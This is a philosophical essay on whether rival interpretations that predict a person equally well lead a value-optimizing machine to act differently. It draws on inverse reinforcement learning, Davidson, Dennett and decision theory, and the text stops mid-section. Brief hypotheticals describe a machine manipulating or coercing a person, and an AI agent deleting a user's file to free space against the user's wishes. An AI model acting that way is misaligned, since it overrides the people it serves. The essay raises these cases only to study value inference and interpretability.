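# Interpretations that predict a person equally well, and whether they still agree when a machine optimizes the values they attribute

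## Predicting a person and acting on her values are different uses of an interpretation

An interpretation of a person explains what she does by describing what she values, what she believes and how she decides. A woman carrying an umbrella may hate getting wet and expect rain, or she may like how the umbrella looks and have no view about the weather. Most behaviour fits more than one interpretation. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether anything settles which one is right, and economists face a version of the problem when they ask whether a purchase reflects a preference or a mistake. It became a problem for engineers too in 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from what she does.

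An interpretation of a person can be used to predict her behaviour or to act on her behalf. Two interpretations are predictively equivalent over a range of situations if they predict the same behaviour in every situation in that range. Someone who only wants predictions within the range has no reason to care which one she uses. A helper acting on the person's behalf, however, takes only the values from an interpretation and looks for whatever serves them best. Some philosophers hold that the choice between equally predictive interpretations is harmless, but they had prediction and understanding in mind. It is reasonable to ask whether the choice is still harmless when the helper is a powerful machine.

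### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, provide terms for stating the question precisely. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the person. A planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy. It may be perfectly rational, or it may be forgetful, impulsive and bad at arithmetic, and in this scheme it also has to include the person's false beliefs. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and π the person's policy, the pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her behaviour when *p*(*R*) = π.

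Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows π completely. He can predict the person without error in every situation of the environment, so watching her longer would not resolve any uncertainty he still has about her values.

An optimizer is a system that uses its own planner and beliefs to search for the action that scores highest on a given reward function. The regret of a policy π under a reward function *R* is the value the best policy for *R* would achieve minus the value π achieves, or Reg(π, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*π(*R*). The same policy can have zero regret under one reward function and high regret under another.

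Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for extracting a reward function instead of copying a person's policy: the machine may have to outperform her, work in an environment where she never acted, or be open to inspection. A copied policy does at best what she would have done. The practice of extracting reward functions has also spread well beyond robotics. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan describes a field that moved from writing objectives by hand to learning them from human feedback, including for language models.

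### Ada's dessert

Ada, an invented person, has dessert at home every evening. There is always fruit on the table. There is also a cake, which is within reach on some evenings and in the kitchen on others. Ada takes the cake when it is within reach, and takes fruit when she would have to fetch the cake.

Under interpretation A, fruit is worth 6 to Ada and cake is worth 4, wherever the cake is. When cake is within reach, an impulse makes her choose as if it were worth 5 more, without changing what it is worth to her. Under interpretation B, fruit is worth 6, cake she has to fetch is worth 4, cake within reach is worth 9, and Ada makes no errors. B has an ordinary explanation, though it may look contrived: she likes cake a good deal, and having to get up from the table makes it worth 5 less to her.

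When the cake is within reach, A gives it a pull of 4 + 5 = 9 against 6 for the fruit, and B also compares 9 with 6, so both predict that Ada will take the cake. When the cake is in the kitchen, both compare 4 with 6 and predict that she will take the fruit. We therefore can't distinguish A from B by observing her choice on any evening. But each time she takes the cake, she has a regret of 2 under the reward function in A and none under the one in B.

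Suppose a machine now sets the table. It can predict Ada's choices perfectly, but it decides only where the cake goes and leaves the eating to her.

| Where the machine puts the cake | What Ada takes | Worth to her under A | Worth to her under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | Cake | 4 | 9 |
| In the kitchen | Fruit | 6 | 6 |

A machine that works from A puts the cake away, because under A that is worth 6 to Ada and leaving it within reach is worth 4. A machine that works from B puts the cake within reach, because under B that is worth 9 and putting it away is worth 6. If A is right, the plan based on B leaves Ada worse off by 2 every evening, and if B is right, the plan based on A leaves her worse off by 3.

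The values 3 under B and 2 under A cannot be compared without a common unit, because they come from different reward functions. A reward function keeps all its rankings, including its rankings of gambles, under a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every value by the same positive number and adds a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this freedom of scale as unproblematic, since it changes no preference. But it cannot explain the difference between A and B, because A ranks fruit above cake within reach, B ranks it below, and no positive affine transformation reverses an order.

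Human planners have long been in the machine's position. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's well-known example of a cafeteria director who knows that customers favour whatever is displayed prominently. She has to display something prominently, so she cannot avoid influencing them. The paper also describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would be hungry, were more likely to pick a snack like a Mars bar than workers who chose just after lunch. The time of choosing is a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week, but as the paper points out, this does not settle whether an apple or a Mars bar is the better choice.

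Nothing in Ada's record of desserts supports the feeling, which many readers will have, that A is obviously the right story. A may be right, but the feeling comes from what readers know about cake and about themselves. Infante and colleagues go further and object to any attempt to reveal a person's true preferences by subtracting her errors, because they think it imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Beck (2023) replies in *The Econ within or the Econ above* that the project can make sense without such an agent. The arithmetic above requires only that a machine could be working from either interpretation.

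### The range of agreement

Predictive equivalence is always relative to some range of choices. A and B agree about Ada's choices at the table, but not about her choices of how someone should lay it, which is what the machine decides. Their plans diverge even though Ada has sat down to both tables many times.

An obvious remedy is to ask Ada in the morning where she would like the cake. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, show how preferences over sets of options, or menus, can identify what a person would commit herself to, what tempts her, and how hard it is for her to resist. In their model, a menu is worth the highest sum of considered value and temptation that it offers, minus the highest temptation in it. Using the numbers from A, with a temptation of 5 for cake within reach and none for anything else, the table with cake within reach is worth 9 − 5 = 4 and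 the table with cake in the kitchen is worth 6 − 0 = 6. If Ada fits A and foresees her impulse, she will ask for the cake to stay in the kitchen, but if she fits B, she will want it beside her. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested such choices in a laboratory. She gave subjects a tedious task with a story as the temptation, and elicited their preferences between menus with and without access to the story. A random mechanism then decided how to implement those preferences, so she could also observe some subjects facing the temptation after they had asked to avoid it.

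So the morning question separates A from B as they stand, but not every similar pair. Suppose Ada can smell the cake in the morning, and the impulse is already making her ask for it within reach. This amended version of A predicts the same request and the same dessert as B, but a machine that works from it still puts the cake away. Or suppose B is amended so that cake within reach really is worth 9 to her, but a magazine has persuaded her that she ought to want it out of sight, and she asks for that by mistake. This version makes the same predictions as the original A about everything Ada does, but a machine that works from it leaves the cake within reach. Each new kind of choice rules out some interpretations, but someone determined enough can amend the ones that remain.

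In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, who has smoked for years and would continue even if a universally effective treatment existed. Perhaps he is in denial about his health, or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts him well across a wide range of situations, including many that will never occur. But most people would not want a machine that assists Bob to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting human actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning human values. The example supports the claim relevant here, that prediction is not sufficient, but doesn't prove it, since someone could insist that Bob does value smoking.

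That dispute could arise because the interpretations are underdetermined or because they are indeterminate. An interpretation is underdetermined when the available evidence does not settle whether it is right. There may still be a fact about it, which better evidence would reveal or which will never be known. An interpretation is indeterminate when no fact, known or unknown, settles whether it is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the distinction to a 1968 exchange between Noam Chomsky and W. V. O. Quine. Chomsky objected that translation is in no worse a position than physics, where the evidence also fails to decide between rival theories, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that even all the physical facts would not settle some choices between translations,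 and that in those cases there is no fact about which translation is right.

The evidence from dessert alone doesn't settle whether A or B is correct, so the choice between them is underdetermined. Whether it is also indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which is correct, depends on what else is true of Ada and on what sort of fact could make something her value. If the choice is only underdetermined, a machine has a reason to find out more by asking her or waiting. If it is indeterminate, there is nothing to find out, but the machine must still decide what to do with the cake.

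### What a machine changes when it optimizes

A machine that optimizes the values an interpretation attributes to a person can use its own planner and beliefs instead of hers, and can reach situations she never faced.

In Ada's case, the relevant change is the change of planner. A and B predict the same behavior from her because each pairs its reward function with a planner that fits it, so *p*A(*R*A) = *p*B(*R*B) = π. A includes the impulse to make its predictions match what she does. An optimizer pairs both reward functions with its own planner, which has no impulse, so the results need not match. A machine that only imitated Ada would behave identically under A and B. The optimizer's actions differ because it is meant to do better for Ada than she does for herself, and A and B differ on what would be better for her.

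Beliefs work in much the same way. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she likes the walk, while one who allows that she didn't know them can conclude that she wanted a drink. As long as she doesn't know the hours, both accounts may predict the same trips. But a helper who does know them will send her on the same walk tomorrow if it follows the first account, and to a different café if it follows the second.

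Armstrong and Mindermann give a sharper example. Alice, holding a strong hand at poker, calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have judged from his confident manner that she will probably lose. Both interpretations explain the call, though for this hand their reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If a machine that could see Bob's cards made the decision for Alice, its best move under one interpretation would be the opposite of its best move under the other, whichever cards he held. As with Ada's morning request, observing a wider range of behaviour would help. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice one could tell what a human Alice wanted from what she did in other circumstances, for instance when she knew Bob's hand, but that anyone who reads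 a human being in this way already relies on many assumptions about what people are like.

An interpretation that has predicted a person well can still fail in a new situation. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which she enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. But if she were offered a short-cut to the goal, the model would wrongly predict that she would carry on with the task. This model is only nearly equivalent to the correct one, but anyone who fits models to real data should probably expect near-equivalence rather than strict equivalence.

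A powerful machine also creates new situations, some of which may involve changing the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can override someone's behaviour by means ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. She rationally pursues one reward function before the intervention and whichever one the machine selected afterwards. An interpretation on which she is always rational and her values never change predicts her correctly until the intervention and wrongly after it. Other interpretations fit her behaviour throughout. One is that she is still rational and now values what the machine has made her pursue. Another is that her values haven't changed and the machine has forced her to act against them. These two interpretations agree about everything she will ever do but disagree about whether the machine has served or wronged her.

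Ada's numbers are made up, and they show only that two interpretations can predict a person equally well but imply different actions on her behalf. Several kinds of evidence bear on how far this problem extends. The philosophers' own arguments come first, because much depends on exactly what they called harmless. Theorems and thought experiments come next, and they address when behaviour can separate beliefs from desires, or values from errors, and what happens to inferred values in a new environment. In controlled experiments with learned rewards, the experimenter often wrote the true reward function and can therefore compute the regret. Nobody can do that for savings plans, recommendation systems and chatbots, so the evidence has to come from what people choose, what they say they want, and how far the two agree.

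## What philosophers mean when they call the choice between interpretations harmless

In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) says more plainly than other philosophers that the choice between rival interpretations is harmless. He says this because he thinks the rivals state the same facts about a person in different notation, as the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales do for temperature. This is a stronger condition than predicting the same behaviour. If two interpretations of someone's values meet it, a helper can use either one as safely as an observer can. Ada's two interpretations do not meet it, and it is unclear how many real pairs do.

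### Two sets of numbers for the same values

Davidson's simplest example, in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), uses numbers to record how much a person values three alternatives. If 1, 2 and 3 capture the meaningful relations between the alternatives, he writes, then −17, −2 and 13 do as well. He adds that indeterminacy of this kind "cannot be of genuine concern" (quoted in Pietroski 1994, *A Defense of Derangement*).

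Let *u* assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to a person's worst, middle and best alternatives, and let *v* assign them −17, −2 and 13. Then *v* = 15*u* − 32, which is a positive affine transformation. Suppose the person can have the middle alternative for certain, or a gamble that gives her the best one with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise. By *u*, the gamble is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and the middle alternative is worth 2. By *v*, the gamble is worth 13*p* − 17(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 17, and the middle alternative is worth −2. On both calculations she should gamble if *p* is greater than one half. The two functions rank all other gambles alike too, because the expected value of *v* is always 15 times the expected value of *u*, minus 32. Two optimizers that have the same beliefs and maximize expected value will therefore act alike even if one uses *u* and the other uses *v*.

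This requires more than ranking the alternatives in the same order. The numbers 1, 2 and 10 rank the three alternatives in the same order as *u*, so they imply the same choices between certain outcomes. But they make the gamble worth 1 + 9*p*, so the person should take it whenever *p* is greater than one ninth. If *p* is 0.3, an optimizer that uses *u* declines the gamble, while one that uses 1, 2 and 10 takes it. An observer who had only seen her choose between certain outcomes could not tell which numbers were right.

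Even a positive affine transformation is harmless only in some cases. If a machine serves Ada and her neighbour by adding up their values, multiplying only Ada's numbers by 15 will make it favour her in nearly every conflict. The added constant can also matter when the numbers describe single dinners, the machine counts a cancelled dinner as zero, and it can influence how many dinners take place. Under *u*, even the worst dinner is better than none, but under *v* the worst and middle dinners are worse than none, so the machine would cancel them. Davidson is right about his own example, which has one person and a fixed set of alternatives.

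No positive affine transformation links Ada's interpretations A and B, since they rank fruit and cake within reach in opposite orders. No other formula would convert A's numbers into B's either. A gives cake the same number in both places, while B gives it two different numbers, and a formula cannot turn one number into two. So A and B are not two scales for the same values, and the example of 1, 2 and 3 gives no reason to think the choice between them is harmless.

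### Keeping to one interpretation

One might object that this test is unfair because it compares only the values that interpretations attribute. A and B also attribute different impulses to Ada, and perhaps they are equivalent as wholes. Davidson gives an example from language of two interpretations that differ in their parts but are equivalent as wholes.

We ordinarily take "Rome" to refer to Rome and "is a city in Italy" to apply to cities in Italy. Davidson describes a shifted scheme, in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. On the shifted scheme, "Rome is a city in Italy" is true if the area 100 miles south of Rome has an Italian city 100 miles to its north. That is the case exactly when Rome is a city in Italy, so the sentence has equivalent truth conditions on both schemes. Davidson argues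 that no evidence could show that one scheme is better than the other, because only whole sentences have a use in communication. Philosophers call this the inscrutability of reference.

He adds the condition that an interpreter must keep to one scheme, just as someone who reports a temperature has to keep to Fahrenheit or Celsius. If she interprets "Rome" by the ordinary scheme and "is a city in Italy" by the shifted one, she turns a true sentence into a false one.

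Davidson does not discuss what happens when someone acts on an interpretation, but his example extends easily to that case. Suppose a passenger asks a pilot to fly to Rome. A pilot who uses the shifted scheme throughout will take "Rome" to stand for a patch of the Tyrrhenian Sea, and "fly to" to stand for flying to a point 100 miles north of whatever the next word stands for, so he will land in Rome. But a pilot who takes only "Rome" from the shifted scheme and understands "fly to" in the usual way will end up over the sea.

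An optimizer resembles the second pilot, because it takes the reward function and leaves behind the planner that came with it. Even if Davidson would accept A and B, each taken whole, as equally correct accounts of Ada, it would not follow that a machine can take the values from either one and combine them with its own planner. This is probably the most important limit on what we can conclude about machines from his verdict.

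Shifting what words refer to leaves the truth value of every sentence unchanged, but Davidson also accepts a kind of indeterminacy that changes the truth values of some sentences. He reports that he often disagrees with other people about whether something is green or blue, and that there is a fairly definite range of things he calls green and they call blue. He could be wrong about the colour of these things, or he could be using the two words a little differently from everyone else. He thinks there may be no way to decide, because an interpreter can make either account fit by adjusting what she says about his other beliefs and sentences. Some of his statements about colour are false on the first account and true on the second.

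Suppose the speaker asks a decorator to paint his study green, and the decorator has only one tin of paint, in a shade that the speaker calls green and most people call blue. The decorator can predict that the speaker will be pleased with it. If the speaker is wrong about colours, he wants a green room and won't get one, though he will never notice. If he uses the words differently, the paint is exactly what he asked for. This is much closer to Ada's case than Rome is, since one interpretation attributes an error and the other does not. Davidson uses the colours to argue that a speaker knows what he thinks on either interpretation. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether the decorator should use the paint.

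### Whether interpretations are enough like scales

When Davidson defends indeterminacy, he is mostly defending the reality of the mind. John Searle found it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of the same thought could both be correct, and Jerry Fodor thought that indeterminacy threatened the reality of beliefs and desires. Davidson answers that we can state a weight in pounds or kilograms, and nobody concludes from this that weight isn't real. He says Searle and Fodor treat the words we choose to describe a thought as if they were part of the thought. He compares this to thinking that a yardstick changes when we describe its length as 36 inches instead of a yard.

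Pietroski defends the same inference. Temperature can be measured on more than one correct scale, and no fact makes one of them the only correct scale. It does not follow that there is no fact about what the temperature is, because each scale can describe it correctly. If interpretation is like this, the existence of several correct interpretations of a speaker does not show that there is nothing for them to be correct about.

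This is a good answer to someone who doubts that people have beliefs. It helps a machine choose between reward functions only if the comparison with measurement scales is close, and several philosophers have asked how close it is. Rogonyan (2016), in *Measuring the Mental*, discusses Tim Crane's objection that a person's belief that there is no beer here and their desire for beer are two different states, whereas "2.2 pounds" and "1 kilogram" pick out the same weight. Rogonyan replies that the analogy is about two descriptions of one state, and that Crane has described two states. The reply seems right, but it assumes that we can tell when two interpretations describe the same state.

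Piers Rawling, who wrote his dissertation under Davidson, argues that we cannot. In comments to the Florida Philosophical Association in 2006, he asks what stays the same when we change from one scale of length to another. We can convert yards to feet by multiplying by three, and Rawling notes that interpretations have no such conversion rule. Davidson accepted that the analogy has gaps of this sort. But even without the rule, the scales apply to the same physical objects and agree about which objects are at least as long as which others.

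Rawling then looks for something that stays the same across interpretations, and finds only how the person is disposed to move in given circumstances. Every interpretation must also satisfy the principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to treat the person as largely rational and as having largely true beliefs about her surroundings. Beliefs and desires do not stay the same, because we identify a belief partly by its content, and the content varies. We also cannot always match the beliefs in one interpretation with those in another. For example, one interpretation may treat a movement as a signal, which requires a complex of beliefs and intentions, while another treats it as a scratch, which requires fewer or perhaps none. Rawling concludes that beliefs and desires begin to look like mere posits, useful for organizing behaviour but not real states of a person. Davidson wanted the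 analogy to block that conclusion. Rawling prefers to keep beliefs and deny that interpretation is as indeterminate as Davidson supposed.

Rogonyan, however, follows Davidson in holding that a sentence keeps the same role in the speaker's language even where two theories give it different truth conditions. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (*Erkenntnis*, 1995) distinguishes indeterminacy of reference from indeterminacy of truth and concludes that both have an equivalent in the theory of measurement. Shifted reference is a case of indeterminacy of reference, and the green and blue objects appear to be a case of indeterminacy of truth.

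This argument may not matter for a helper, though, because neither view of the analogy shows that it is safe to optimize whichever reward function we happen to have. If Rawling is right, adequate interpretations must satisfy charity but otherwise need to agree only about behavioural dispositions. Two interpretations can meet these requirements and still disagree about what is good for the person, and no conversion rule guarantees that optimizers will act alike on both. If the defenders of the analogy are right, correct interpretations must also preserve something deeper, such as the relations of subjective value in the example of 1, 2 and 3. In that case at most one of A and B is correct, so they are not two notations for the same facts, and Davidson never said that choosing between such interpretations was harmless.

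### Quine's translators and Dennett's gamblers

Davidson took the idea of indeterminacy from Quine, who wrote about translation. A translation manual is a set of rules for turning the sentences of one language into sentences of another. Quine held that two manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, in any circumstances, and still give translations that nobody would regard as equivalent. Rawling quotes Quine's formula that translation is indeterminate relative to "the totality of speech dispositions", which covers far more than a record of Ada's desserts because it includes everything she would say if anyone asked her. A and B as they stand are not rivals in Quine's sense, because they disagree about what she would ask for in the morning. The amended versions, on which she asks for the cake under an impulse or asks for the wrong thing because of a magazine, come closer.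 Quine claims that no fact makes one manual the right one. This doesn't settle whether it matters which manual somebody acts on, and a translator who has to pass on the speaker's wishes might well answer that question differently from a linguist who only has to describe the language.

Dennett (1991) requires even less predictive agreement in *Real Patterns*, where he calls the comparison with temperature scales a flawed analogy. He instead compares an interpretation to a description of a noisy picture. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots, alternating between ten black and ten white, except for some that a computer has changed at random. One observer may describe such a picture as plain black and white bars and accept many exceptions, while another may find a more complicated pattern with fewer exceptions. Both can make money betting on the next dot if each allows for the right number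 of errors, and Dennett thinks there may be no ground for saying that one of them has found the real pattern.

Dennett then imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline but differ in detail, and sometimes lead to different predictions. Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Dennett says, this need not be a decisive victory for Brown, because Jones may have been right on other occasions, such as whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Each of them treats his own failures as noise. If neither can find a pattern in the failures that would improve his account, there could be two reliable interpretations that disagree in crucial cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them. Dennett still thinks that some interpretations are simply wrong,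 such as one whose defender has to explain that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, then explain the mistake by some fantasy, and the fantasy by something else.

Davidson replied that prediction is largely beside the point here. We can't predict what someone will do from a description of their beliefs and desires without a theory of how these lead to action. In the terms used for Ada, we can't predict anything from a reward function without a planner. People can accept the same description and hold different theories, so a difference in predictions does not prove that two descriptions are incompatible. Davidson does not mention that different theories of action can also make different descriptions yield the same prediction. Two descriptions that agree in prediction, such as A and B, are therefore not necessarily compatible.

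In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett recalls a case much like Ada's. Two people agree exactly about how a device will behave, but they interpret it as two different Turing machines, each running a different program. Both think the device sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its operations are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which machine it really is. That may be acceptable to people who only watch the device, but someone repairing it has to know which operations to correct, and a repair that follows one interpretation will remove behaviour that the other counts as correct.

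Dennett allows that such choices sometimes matter. He says that the disagreement about Ella's suicide is not trivial, and that the choice of a pattern may depend on how dangerous errors are, how quickly we can find the pattern and how much effort we can spare. But the interpreters in his examples mostly place bets, and a person who bets on his own interpretation is the one who loses if it is wrong. If Brown and Jones were Ella's friends, Jones's error would harm her. Dennett leaves the choice to the observer's pragmatic reasons, which depend on whether the observer intends to help or to bet.

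### Whether perfect rivals exist

All this might matter little in practice if equally good interpretations hardly ever occur. In later work Dennett compared interpretation to a crossword puzzle. Constructing a small crossword with two complete solutions takes some ingenuity, and it gets much harder as the grid grows, because nearly every letter has to fit both a word across and a word down. Similarly, each new thing we learn about a person has to fit with everything else we say about her, so few rival interpretations should survive as we learn more.

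The crossword comparison is less reassuring for values than it may be for meanings. In a crossword, changing one word forces changes in the words that cross it, and those words have clues of their own. A and B were easy to construct because nothing in the example fixed the size of Ada's impulse. We raised the value of cake within reach from 4 to 9 and removed an impulse worth 5, and every prediction stayed the same. More behaviour will make rival interpretations rare only if something also limits which errors an interpreter may attribute to a person. Ordinary interpreters accept such limits. For instance, they would want to know whether Ada's impulse also affects how she chooses between other tempting things. Whether a machine's interpretations are limited in the same way depends on how somebody builds it.

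David Lewis held a stricter view. His paper *Radical Interpretation* appeared in 1974 in the same volume of *Synthese* as *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*. Lewis asked how the facts about someone as a physical system settle what she believes, wants and means. He treated this as a problem with constraints, such as that her beliefs should be reasonable given her evidence, and that her actions should serve her desires according to her beliefs. If two perfect solutions gave her different beliefs or desires, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He stated this as a conviction, and it is hard to see how he could have proved it.

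For Lewis, then, if two interpretations both fit a person perfectly, we would be missing a constraint, and a helper who picked one at random might be wrong about the person. The choice would therefore not be harmless, and the problem would be one of underdetermination. But this view only covers perfect solutions. Real people are forgetful and inconsistent, and perhaps no interpretation fits any of them perfectly. Several imperfect ones could then fit about equally well, and Lewis's view provides no guidance for a helper in that case. It also offers little to a helper who has to act before anyone has found the missing constraint.

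### Reading the attitudes of an AI agent

Philosophers have recently raised the same worry about interpreting machines. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers try to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, as well as mechanisms. One aim is what he calls thought logging, a systematic way of turning a system's internal processes into a running record of its attitudes. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, notes that this is appealing for safety because whether an AI agent is trustworthy seems to depend on whether it has the beliefs and desires of a trustworthy system. The proposal also sidesteps the question of whether the agent is conscious.

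According to the abstract, several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint on interpreting an agent, even if the constraints include ideal rationality and take account of the agent's internal organization. If so, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to log, and what a thought log contains will depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. This is an objection to interpretivism, the view that to have a belief or desire is to be assigned it by the best interpretation of one's behaviour and organization. An interpretivist cannot reply that the evidence is merely incomplete, because on this view nothing beyond the best interpretation could settle which attitudes the agent has. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to single out one set of attitudes.

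Davidson would probably have disputed the word "incompatible". If two thought logs differed only as Fahrenheit and Celsius records of the same day's weather do, an inspector could convert one into the other, and it wouldn't matter which she had. But suppose an agent deletes a file that its user wanted to keep. One log might record a wish to help the user and a false belief that the file was a duplicate. Another might record a true belief about the file and a wish to free up space whatever the user wanted. With suitable adjustments elsewhere, both might fit everything the agent has done so far. An inspector who reads the first log will correct the agent's information, and one who reads the second will change its goals or take it out of service. The abstract offers no such case and no evidence about actual systems, so it shows at most that thought logging needs an answer to an old question.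 Researchers can also examine and alter an AI system's internal processes in ways that nobody can with Ada's. This gives them far more evidence, although the philosophers the abstract draws on would say that evidence alone may not be enough.

### What has to agree

These authors disagree about what makes two interpretations equally good, and they had different uses in mind.

| | What equally good interpretations share | Over what range | Use in view |
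|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Every significant relation among the person's attitudes and utterances | All the evidence for interpreting her | Understanding what she says and thinks |
| Quine | Fit with what speakers are disposed to say | All their speech dispositions | Translation |
| Dennett | Reliable and compact prediction, with some disagreements | Behaviour over the long run | Mainly prediction |
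| Lewis | Perfect fit with every constraint, which he thought only one could achieve | All the physical facts about the person | Settling what she believes, wants and means |
| *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* | Fit with all the constraints on interpretation | The agent's behaviour and internal organization | Explaining AI agents and judging whether to trust them |

The conference abstract comes closest to a practical use, since people act on their judgements of trust. But none of these authors considered a helper that takes the values from an interpretation and pursues them by other means. Such a helper needs the interpretations to agree in a different way. A choice between two reward functions is harmless to it if the option it would pick under one has no regret under the other.

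Two reward functions can pass this test without being equivalent. For example, if there is no cake in the house, a machine working from A and one working from B will both give Ada fruit. If one reward function is a positive affine transformation of the other, they pass for every set of options, within the limits described above. Otherwise, they rank some pair of gambles differently, and whether the choice between them is harmless depends on whether the machine ever gets to choose between such gambles.

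## Theorems and thought experiments on separating beliefs from desires

Representation theorems gave Lewis and Davidson a reason to think that an interpreter could work out what a person believes and wants from what she prefers. These theorems, which decision theorists had already proved, start from axioms about preferences, typically including one that someone who prefers fruit to cake and cake to cheese also prefers fruit to cheese. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, we can describe her as having a probability for each event and a utility, or numerical value, for each outcome, and as preferring whatever has the highest expected utility. A uniqueness condition specifies how far these numbers can vary without changing any preference.

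Frank Ramsey devised an early method for measuring a person's probabilities and utilities. Suppose tomorrow will be either rainy or sunny, and a woman is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if it is sunny. The interpreter attributes to her a probability of one half for rain. He can then use bets on rain to measure her utilities, because anything she likes exactly as much as an even chance of her best and worst prizes must have a utility halfway between theirs. Once he knows her utilities, he can work out the probabilities she gives other events from the odds she accepts on them.

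### What Jeffrey's theory leaves open

Davidson thought that an interpreter could not begin this way, because describing the gambles to the person would already require understanding her language. He and Lewis both relied instead on a theorem that Ethan Bolker published in 1966 for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, people have preferences about which propositions are true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

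Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, describe how Lewis and Davidson each used the theorem. Lewis regarded decision theory as a tidy statement of what everyone already assumes about belief, desire and choice. His interpreter looks at a person's behaviour and assigns her beliefs and desires under which she maximizes expected utility. Davidson replaced propositions with sentences of the person's own language. His interpreter observes which sentences she would rather have true, without knowing what any of them means. He uses the pattern of her preferences to identify her word for "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not", and then calculates how confident she is in each sentence. He assigns meanings last, choosing them so that most of the sentences she accepts come out true.

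The theorem does not fix enough for either purpose. Set the desirability of something certain to be true, such as that it will either rain or not rain, at 0. Suppose a probability function *P* and a desirability function *D* fit the person's preferences. Then the following functions fit them equally well:

*P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*) × (1 + *c* *D*(*X*))

*D*′(*X*) = *a* *D*(*X*) / (1 + *c* *D*(*X*))

Here *a* is any positive number, and *c* is any number that keeps 1 + *c* *D*(*X*) positive for every proposition *X*. If the person is not indifferent to everything, no other functions fit. If *c* is 0, only the scale of desirability changes, as in Davidson's example of 1, 2 and 3. Otherwise the probabilities change too. But when we multiply *P*′ by *D*′, the bracket cancels and leaves *a* times the original product. So preferences determine only the products of probability and desirability, up to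 a choice of scale.

Suppose Karla, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call the person they interpret, is waiting for news about her job. Here are two interpretations of her, the second obtained from the first by setting *c* = 1 and *a* = 2:

| | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets a promotion | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| She stays in the same job | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
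| She loses the job | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −2 |

On the first interpretation, Karla expects bad news but would not mind it very much. On the second, she is hopeful and dreads dismissal. Her ranking of everything she might learn is the same on both. For example, the news that she will keep a job of some kind is worth 1/3 on the first and 1/2 on the second, but on both it ranks below promotion and above no news.

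Now suppose a machine that acts for Karla can press her employer for an immediate decision, and calculates that promotion and dismissal would then be equally likely. With the first set of desirabilities, pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, which is better than the 0 for staying in the same job, so the machine presses. With the second set, pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so the machine does not press. The interpretations agree about Karla because each one's probabilities compensate for its desirabilities, and this compensation is lost when the machine substitutes its own probabilities.

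Hattiangadi and Stefánsson claim that the theorem leaves open which of two propositions Karla thinks more likely, as long as the two are logically independent and neither one's probability times its desirability is close to 0. This seems slightly too strong, because if she finds the two equally desirable, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and their order cannot change. They acknowledge that if there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be for Karla, *c* has to be 0 and her preferences fix her probabilities. They doubt that people's desires are like this, and it would be odd if someone had to have such desires to have beliefs at all.

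For Davidson, the problem affects meanings as well as beliefs. If one pair of functions gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, the interpreter may be unable to tell whether the speaker accepts the sentence, and therefore whether a translation should make it true.

### Betting on rain

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem gives a person one probability function for her beliefs and a utility function for her desires that is unique up to a positive affine transformation. It does this by assuming that a prize is worth the same to her whatever else happens. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, and also Edi Karni, have argued that her choices cannot justify this assumption. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility.

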